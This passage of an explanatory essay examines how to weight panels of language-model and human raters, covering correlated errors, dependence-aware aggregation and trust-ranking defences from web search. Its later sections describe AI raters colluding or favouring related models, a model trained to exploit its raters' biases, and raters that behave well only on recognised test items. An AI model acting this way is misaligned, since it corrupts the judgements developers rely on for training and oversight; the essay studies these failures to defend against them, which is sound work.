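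Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 errors that a decision model called Jev was most confident about on each of seven sets of texts. The language models gave the same wrong grade in 96.0% of their verdicts on these 84 items. Independent errors would have produced 50.3%, given how often the models chose that grade on comparable items. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

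Some of these errors, too, are open to dispute. Where several people had graded the text, they had disagreed with one another on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. Jev and the language models also tended to grade lower than people did, possibly because the people followed conventions that the rubrics left out. Whatever the cause of the overlap, it limited the benefit of combining raters. Using Jev's grade when it was confident and one of the three language models' grades otherwise beat the best single rater by at most 2.7 points, even when the researchers chose the confidence cut-off with hindsight.

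Adding many more models doesn't help much either. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) gave 32 models from ten companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, the same three kinds of question that Kohli took from the human-labelled collection. The panel was worth 1.97 independent raters on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on AlphaNLI. These figures imply error correlations between 0.43 and 0.49, higher than among Kohli's nine older models.

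Li and colleagues also measured how closely the panel's split between labels matched the split among people. If 60 of 100 people choose one label and 40 another, a panel that splits 60–40 matches them perfectly. By this measure, the 32 models did about as well as 2.3 randomly chosen people on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. An unlimited number of similar models would do only as well as 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7 people. A developer who wants to know what share of users would object to an answer might therefore learn more from five people than from 32 models.

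The panel was equivalent to between 4.2 and 6.5 people when the researchers instead measured how varied the models' differences from people were. The two measures give different results because the models in a panel can be wrong in many different ways and still have an average far from human opinion.

### Why weights helped one panel and not another

Weighting worked better for Rozza and colleagues. Their nine small models together beat the best of the nine when the weights were learned from agreement, but this required eight answers per model. With one answer per model, weights based on known answers raised the majority vote by 10 points, but it was still two points below the best model.

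These models also shared errors. When two of them were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 10 to 12 percentage points more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The panels differed more obviously in how much their members' accuracy varied. Accuracy ranged from 24.4% to 75.0% among Rozza and colleagues' models, but only from 64.4% to 71.8% among Kohli's nine models on MNLI.

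When a question has m wrong options, the log-odds weight for a rater with accuracy p becomes ln(mp/(1 − p)), so a rater who guesses at random still gets zero. For questions with four options, the small models' weights range from about 0 to 2.20, so a few strong models can outvote several weak ones.

On MNLI, which has three labels, the nine models' weights range only from 1.29 to 1.63. The best four total 6.08 and the other five total 6.77, so no four models can outvote the other five. Similarly, no three can outvote any four. The weights could therefore change the result only by breaking ties, and only 11 of the 1,000 questions were tied. Accuracy weights could hardly have gained more than the 0.2 points Kohli found, whether or not the models shared errors.

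But similar accuracy doesn't explain the results on the other three datasets, where the best model was 2.5 to 6.5 points ahead of the vote and accuracy weights still gained nothing. Putting all the weight on the best model would have closed a third to a half of the gap between the panel's vote and independent voting. Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent view from the panel. That may be right, but a developer with an answer key could still have beaten the majority vote by using the best model alone. The comparison slightly favors the best model, because Kohli identified it on the same questions he used to score it.

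The contrast between the two studies therefore has two causes. Weights make little difference when raters are almost equally accurate. When one rater is clearly better and the others tend to repeat one another's mistakes, weights based on individual accuracy give the better rater too little influence, as with the specialist and the four copies.

The Colombian panel falls between these cases, with accuracies from 57.7% to 90.5%. Log-odds weights would let its best six models outvote the other nine, so weighting could change some results. Manrique and colleagues conclude that consensus can't improve reliability, but the only vote they report is unweighted.

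A controlled test would compare panels with the same error correlation but different spreads of accuracy. Li and colleagues have published the votes of all 32 models, so other researchers could assemble such panels without collecting new data.

### Modelling the overlap

A developer who knows which raters tend to be wrong together can count their agreement for less. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) works out how to do this for votes between two options. Its model has a number for each rater and a number for each pair that measures how strongly the two tend to vote together.

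When these pair numbers are the same whichever option is correct, the best rule is still a weighted vote, but with weights that account for the overlap. Each of the four copies would then get a weight of about 0.15 instead of 0.62, and the specialist would outvote them.

When the overlap between raters' votes depends on which option is correct, the pattern of agreement is evidence about the answer. Suppose models screening comments nearly all vote the same way on toxic comments, sometimes wrongly, but split evenly on harmless ones. A near-unanimous vote of "harmless" would then be a sign that the comment is toxic. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that in cases like this, a rule that assumes raters err independently can keep making mistakes no matter how many raters are added, while a rule that uses the pattern of agreement becomes almost perfect as the panel grows. The example is artificial,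 but their method also beat older ones when six models judged relevance, toxicity and summaries.

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach, which also works for numerical scores. It treats the models' scores as the result of several hidden influences. One is the quality of the answer, and the others are features that sway several models at once, such as length or style. It estimates these influences from the pattern of scores, then weights each model by how closely its scores follow quality. Across 12 benchmarks, it reduced error by up to 26.8%.

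It is hard to know which hidden influence is quality. Zhao and colleagues usually assume it's the strongest one the models share. If nine models prefer long answers more consistently than they prefer correct ones, the method would treat length as quality and give the most weight to the models that prefer length most strongly. A small set of answers rated by people can guard against this, so the method may still need some kind of answer key.

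Other attempts have been less successful. Kohli tried weights that account for correlations between models. They raised accuracy on RewardBench from 92.7% to 94.1%, closing a fifth of the shortfall, but lowered it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%. He leaves this method out of the 11% figure because it was unstable. Rozza and colleagues added to their model a tempting wrong answer that could attract a group of raters together, and accuracy fell by about half a point.

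The methods that track each pair of raters also need a lot of data. Nine raters form 36 pairs, so separate estimates for ten topics would mean measuring 360 correlations as well as 90 accuracies. With 20 test questions per topic, most estimates would be little better than noise. It would probably be safer to measure the correlations once, over all topics, and let only the accuracies vary by topic.

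### Choosing raters with different errors

Developers often use models from different companies to get independent opinions, but the evidence that this works is weak. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation on MNLI was 0.44 for pairs of models from the same company and 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. On RewardBench the difference between the two kinds of pairs was larger, at 0.11.

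Rozza and colleagues found no sign that shared pre-training ancestry affects how often models give the same wrong answer. The excess of identical wrong answers was 10.3 points for pairs of models with common ancestry and 11.6 for pairs without it. In the Colombian study, models grouped by ability more than by company, and Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5.

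A developer should therefore measure directly how much the raters' errors overlap. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout had a correlation of only 0.16 on MNLI, which makes the pair equivalent to 1.72 independent raters. That is slightly more than the average of 1.69 for three of Kohli's models chosen at random.

The formula for the effective number does not account for accuracy, so a high value is not a good goal in itself. A rater that picks labels at random has errors that are uncorrelated with the other raters' errors. Adding one to Kohli's panel would raise the effective number on MNLI from 2.18 to about 2.62, even though its votes would contain no information.

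Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate of their 32 models and replaced up to two models in each, looking for panels that were both more accurate and more varied. They found such panels on all three datasets and on a fourth about toxic comments. The panels they chose for variety were 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate than the original ones. The models they removed ranked between first and sixth in accuracy, and the ones they added between 15th and last, so the benefit came from removing strong models that duplicated one another.

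The gains in accuracy may be partly luck. The researchers used the same 1,000 questions to compare thousands of possible panels and to measure the improvement. A gain of 0.1 percentage points is one more correct answer, and some of those panels would do that well by chance. Choosing the panel on one set of questions and scoring it on another would be a fair test.

### Adding people to a panel of models

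The value of a panel that mixes people and models depends on how much the people's errors overlap with the models' errors. People's errors overlap less with one another than models' errors do, which makes mixed panels attractive, but the figures for people alone don't measure the overlap between the two groups. Kohli leaves open whether mixed panels would help.

His results suggest how much influence a person might deserve. When nine models agreed on an MNLI answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, roughly as often as the specialist in the medical example. If the same held for medical answers, a doctor who was right more than about 91% of the time, and whose errors were independent of the models', should overrule all nine. Under log-odds weights that assumed independence, the doctor would have to be almost infallible to overrule them.

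Specialists may also be more useful additions to a panel of models than crowd workers. In Jha's comparison, all three models agreed with the crowd workers more often than with the specialists. If the specialists were right on those questions, crowd workers would tend to repeat the models' mistakes, so adding them would put more humans on the panel without correcting many of its errors.

A developer doesn't need people to check every question. The questions on which the models disagree are natural ones to check, since Kohli's panel was right only 63.1% of the time on MNLI questions where it wasn't unanimous. But checking only those would miss every mistake that all the models made. Having people also check a random sample of unanimous verdicts would show how common such mistakes are and whether they are concentrated in particular topics.

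### What topical weights can still do

Suppose model X gets 10% of medical questions wrong, and model Y gets the same questions wrong plus another 25%. Whenever they disagree, X is right, so Y should have no weight on medicine, even though it is right 65% of the time and its log-odds weight is 0.62. If the pattern is reversed on tax, X should have no weight there.

When raters share many of their errors, combining their opinions matters less, and topical weights are useful mainly for finding the best rater on each topic. How much this helps depends on whether the best rater changes from topic to topic. In the test by Rozza and colleagues, the best model overall was not the best at arithmetic. Using the best model for each of the four sources of questions would have given 76.3% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for one model throughout. In the Colombian study, the models ranked in largely the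 same order across ten areas of law, from family law to tax, so separate weights for those areas would mostly have selected the same few models.

Weighted panels can still beat routing when other raters can correct the strongest rater's mistakes. The panel of small models was right on 79.8% of the arithmetic problems, 20 points above the model that was best overall and several points above the model that was best at arithmetic. On the two largest sets of questions, the model that was best overall was also the strongest, and the panel only matched it.

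A developer can check whether the other raters add anything by comparing the weighted panel with its best member on each topic, using questions that weren't used to set the weights or choose that member. If the panel does no better on a topic, the developer can send that topic to the best rater alone and spend the savings on human checks.

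## How raters and trained models can distort the weights

Sending every medical prompt to the best medical rater works as long as that rater's mistakes stay as rare as they were in testing. They may become more common because raters benefit from having more weight, just as websites make money from a high search rank, and because training rewards a model for finding whatever its raters overvalue.

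### Link farms and vetted seeds

Spammers began manufacturing links once search engines started counting them. *Link Spam Alliances* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) studies link farms, which are groups of pages that a spammer controls and uses to promote a target page. Each page added to the farm raises the target's PageRank by the same amount, because the surfer in plain PageRank jumps to every page equally often, so even a worthless new page has a little importance to pass on. A rating system that gave every new account some weight would have the same weakness.

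TrustRank removes this starting share by sending the jumps only to vetted sites. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, tested it on the 31 million sites indexed by the search engine AltaVista. They first ranked sites by how much of the web a surfer could reach from them. Many of the top sites were spam, often copies of the entire Open Directory. After dropping sites that no major directory listed, they examined 1,250 by hand and kept 178. Each had to be free of spam and run by an identifiable body, such as a university or government agency, because sites run by such bodies seemed less likely to deteriorate.

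"Combating Web Spam with TrustRank" compared TrustRank with PageRank by dividing each ranking into 20 groups, from the top 86 sites to the bottom 5 million, and checking a sample for spam. The top five TrustRank groups contained virtually no spam, while almost 20% of the second-highest PageRank group was spam. One of the researchers classified the test sites himself, so the figures depend on his judgement, but the difference is large.

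EigenTrust's pre-trusted computers serve the same purpose. Kamvar and colleagues worried about groups whose members give one another high trust and everyone else low trust. The jumps return some trust to the pre-trusted computers at every step, so such a group can't accumulate all the trust.

There is also a theoretical reason to treat some participants as special. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, cites Cheng and Friedman's proof that someone can gain by adding fake identities in any reputation system that judges participants only by their position in the network. A seed set breaks the symmetry between participants, although Prost notes that EigenTrust still isn't fully proof against fake identities, since its seeds only limit the damage.

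### Bad seeds and misled seeds

A seed set offers little protection if the seeds are bad. Kamvar and colleagues warn that pre-trusted computers must not belong to a malicious group, and suggest choosing very few of them. Haveliwala, who worried about hostile directory editors, relied instead on having many editors. Thousands of volunteers compiled the Open Directory, so no one party could easily control it.

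Haveliwala's 280,000 directory pages average about 17,500 per topic, so one bad listing would receive a tiny share of the jumps. If a developer has ten trusted doctors, one bad doctor receives 10%. But the developer can check ten doctors individually, which would be impractical for 17,500 pages.

Honest seeds can also endorse bad pages by mistake. TrustRank relies on the assumption that good sites seldom link to spam, but Gyöngyi and colleagues note that site owners are sometimes tricked into linking to it. In their example of a seven-page web, a spam page linked from a good seed scored 0.13, just above one good page's 0.12. Another good page scored zero because no page linked to it. More than 13 million of the real sites they studied also had no incoming links. A capable new rater whom nobody has endorsed would likewise score zero.

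A mistaken endorsement can do more damage on a topic with many seeds. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a spam page that fools part of a heavily seeded sports community could outrank good pages on image processing. Separate weights for each topic would help contain the mistake, provided that sports endorsements didn't count toward other topics.

A trust system that resists some attacks can still fail against others. Donato, Paniccia and colleagues report that EigenTrust is very effective against three natural attacks by malicious groups but performs poorly against an attack organised by two kinds of malicious participant.

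### Raters that favour one another

*EigenBench*, which has models judge one another's answers, tested the effect of collusion. The researchers started with three ordinary versions of one model and added as many as five more that were instructed to favour one another. The colluders' scores rose rapidly as their number grew. The scores of the original three changed little relative to one another, even when the colluders were in the majority.

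This result is less reassuring than it sounds, because *EigenBench* fixed the average score of the original three models before comparing their scores. If three honest models each start with a third of the weight and colluders take 60% of the total, the honest models fall to about 13% each, but their scores relative to one another stay the same. The comparison therefore doesn't show the lost 60%, which would matter to a developer using the scores as weights. The colluders also didn't always follow their instructions. The researchers expect that with a more forceful prompt, colluders would dominate the ranking once they were a majority.

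Models can favour one another without being told to. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that language models recognize and favour their own writing. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) cites this as a reason a model held back to check a panel may not be independent of it.

EigenBench's measurements show at most slight favouritism among related models. When Claude 3.5 Haiku joined a group containing Claude 4 Sonnet, Sonnet's kindness score rose from 1530 to 1543. Haiku scored 1420 in that group, against 1427 in a group without Sonnet. When these scores are converted back to trust, the two models together gained about 4% relative to the other four. That could be noise, and the researchers designed the test to check whether rankings were stable, not to look for favouritism. In another test, five models each wrote a constitution for conservatism, and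 none appeared to gain from being judged by its own.

Leaving out each model's judgement of itself would prevent it from favouring its own answers directly, but not from favouring a relative's.

Even without collusion, favouritism grows when the favoured models also gain weight. Suppose ten models write equally good answers and three are relatives. The seven neutral judges divide their trust equally, giving the relatives 30% in total, while each relative gives the three of them 80%. If every judge counts equally, the relatives' share is

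0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 45%

EigenTrust uses this share as their weight in the next round:

0.55 × 0.3 + 0.45 × 0.8 = 52.5%

The share rises until it settles at 60%, twice what the relatives deserve. In general, if neutral judges give the group a share b and its members give it b + g, the final share is b/(1 − g), as long as the members give some trust to outsiders. A small bias has a much weaker effect. If the relatives gave themselves 50% instead of 80%, their share would be 36% with equally weighted judges and 37.5% with EigenTrust.

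Human seeds reduce the distortion. If a quarter of the trust at each step comes from people who give the relatives their fair 30%, the relatives end up with 48% instead of 60%. That is still well above 30%, because the models' judgements determine the other three-quarters.

### A model trained to please its raters

A search engine ranks existing pages but doesn't write them, although spammers may rewrite theirs in response. Raters' weighted judgements, by contrast, shape the next language model. That model may then be used to judge answers for training its successors, based on the preferences it was itself trained to satisfy.

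In the example of ten models, suppose the developer trains a new model to score well with the panel and uses it to replace a neutral judge. If the new model learns the relatives' preferences, the group has four members. Neutral judges now give the group 40%, and its members, with the same 50-point bias, give it 90%, so its share settles at 80%. One round of training has raised that share from 60%, although the new model's answers are no better than the other models'.

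Training also changes how much a rater's mistakes matter. A doctor might rate 90% of an ordinary sample of answers correctly but overrate those that cite a clinical guideline, even an irrelevant one. Training on her ratings then rewards the model for citing guidelines, so it produces more of these answers and she makes more mistakes. If she has nearly all the weight on medicine, no other rater can counteract this.

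Afrin and Shihab analyse a simpler version of the problem, in which a model writes K answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest combined score, which is the answer's quality plus the raters' weighted error. If all the answers are equally good, the developer keeps the one the raters overrate most.

For errors that are no more prone to extremes than a bell curve, they prove that the average overstatement of the winner's quality is at most

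√(2v ln K)

Here v is roughly the variance of the weighted error, and ln is the natural logarithm. If the raters overrate all answers to a prompt equally, this adds that amount to the limit but doesn't affect which answer wins. When v is 1, the limit is 1.18 for two answers, 2.63 for 32 and 3.72 for 1,024. Searching through more answers therefore exposes larger errors, though the limit grows slowly.

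The formula holds for any fixed weights, so it can show what happens when one expert gets more weight. Suppose the expert's errors have a variance of 0.25 and are independent of the errors of four generalists. The generalists' errors each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.4 with one another, and the generalists share the remaining weight equally.

| Expert's share of the weight | Variance of the combined error | Limit on overstatement with 32 answers |
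|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 1.18 |
| 69% | 0.17 | 1.09 |
| 100% | 0.25 | 1.32 |

The expert deserves more weight than any other rater, but not all the weight. Capping the expert's share at 50% works better than relying on the expert alone, and nearly as well as the ideal share of 69%. The cap also limits the damage if the developer has overestimated the expert. But if the expert were far more accurate than the others, or shared their mistakes, the cap could make the result worse.

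### What the raters' scores can't show

Disagreement among raters is an unreliable warning, because raters who all make the same mistake agree with one another.

Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can identify these shared mistakes from the raters' scores alone. Suppose every rater gives long answers an extra point. Long answers may really be one point better, or the raters may all overvalue length. The scores are identical in both cases, so telling them apart takes outside evidence or an added assumption. Weights can't replace that evidence, whether they come from topical tests or from raters' judgements of one another.

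They also tested several ways of combining five judges' scores on 120 school mathematics problems. A small model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and each method picked the answer with the best combined score. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for 44 of the problems.

| Method | Problems with a correct answer chosen |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 9 |
| CARE, which tries to allow for shared influences | 11 |
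| Plain average | 12 |
| Weights that account for correlated errors | 13 |

None of these methods was clearly better or worse than the plain average at choosing correct answers, but the best single judge overstated the quality of its choices by 0.104 more than the average did (likely range 0.067 to 0.144). The average of five judges also chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average.

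This is some evidence against giving all the weight to one rater, but it is weak evidence about topical weights. All the problems were in mathematics, and the model that wrote the answers was right only about 3% of the time. The experiment selected finished answers instead of training a model, and a separate training experiment was inconclusive, with only three runs. The formula can cover a search that adapts to earlier scores, but only if the raters' errors still meet the same conditions as before. Afrin and Shihab say this can fail when the model and its raters evolve together.

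### Raters who do well only on the test

A rater can earn a large weight on test items and then judge differently elsewhere. People may take more care when they know they are being tested. If the rater is a model, its training data may have included the test questions. Some raters may change their judgments deliberately, and Prost notes that economists have long studied people who profit from building a false reputation.

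Instructions can also change how a model behaves. EigenBench gave five models five personas, such as a corporate or an empathetic one. The persona accounted for 79% of the variation in their kindness scores, and the model for 21%. These scores describe the models' answers, not their accuracy as judges, but they are a good reason to test model raters with the instructions they will have in real work.

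Hidden test items make this easier to detect. If they look like ordinary comparisons, a rater has to take the same care with everything. Replacing them regularly limits how much a rater can gain from having seen them before, and giving recent results more influence lets the weight fall when performance does. The sources here include no measurements of how well hidden items work in AI preference data. The closest evidence is from EigenTrust, where the pre-trusted computers can stay anonymous. In simulations, their trust scores were above average but rarely the highest, so the scores didn't reveal which computers were pre-trusted.

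Audits of ordinary work can catch raters who do better on test items they recognise. Suppose a rater is right 90% of the time on those items but 65% of the time otherwise. The test items would give the rater a log-odds weight of 2.20, when the rater's ordinary work merits 0.62. If an expert rechecks 20 randomly chosen ordinary judgements from each rater, and the developer investigates anyone with five or more mistakes, the audit would catch this rater about 88% of the time. It would also flag about 4% of raters who are right 90% of the time on ordinary work, so a bad result should lead to more checking before a penalty.

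Random audits are less effective at catching rare problems. If a rater makes mistakes on only 2% of prompts, a random sample of 100 prompts has a 13% chance of including none of those mistakes. Auditing each topic separately helps when the mistakes are concentrated in one subject, but it takes more expert time.

Proving that a whole panel is safe to train against is much harder than catching one bad rater. Afrin and Shihab used 80 pairs of answers to math problems to calculate a guaranteed limit on the panel's error. The limit was valid but too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs.

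The auditors make mistakes too. If an auditor marks a good answer too low, every rater who liked it seems to have made the same error, so the auditor's mistakes can make a panel look as though it has a shared bias. Using two auditors can correct for this if their mistakes are independent. The correction worked in simulations, but independent auditors may be hard to find. When Afrin and Shihab used two models from different families as auditors, the models' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one of the models was therefore unreliable on the open-ended prompts, where developers most need help.

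### Making endorsers share the cost

When weights depend on endorsements, a developer can also penalise whoever endorsed a bad rater. RepuLink, a system described in *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation* (Wu and Konstantinidis, 2026), passes penalties back along the chain of endorsements and reduces them at each step. If each step halves the penalty, someone who endorsed only the bad rater receives half of it, and someone who endorsed only that endorser receives a quarter. An endorser who split their support equally between the bad rater and three others receives an eighth.

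RepuLink also rewards people who endorse good raters, which may keep the penalties from discouraging endorsements altogether. On data from real networks, it outperformed five other trust models on four measures. The rewards caused most of the changes in ranking, while the penalties made smaller, targeted corrections. None of the networks consisted of AI raters, so the results only suggest how it might perform on preference data.

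Another defence is to collect several kinds of evidence and score each participant by the weakest. A rater who scored 90% on questions with known answers, 85% on agreement with other raters and 60% in audits would get an overall score of 60%. In Prost's simulations of scientific publishing, this rule made fake identities and groups of colluders lose rank once they went beyond small-scale manipulation. It also made honest participants' ranks reflect the quality of their work less accurately. With topical weights, a good specialist could similarly lose influence because of one unlucky audit or a few colleagues who disagree with her.

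Penalizing a rater also requires showing that their judgement was wrong. In Prost's simulations, the evidence needed to settle disputes over criticism was seldom available, so few were settled. Penalties would therefore be easier to apply to a doctor's verdict on warfarin and ibuprofen than to her preference for one way of comforting a grieving friend.
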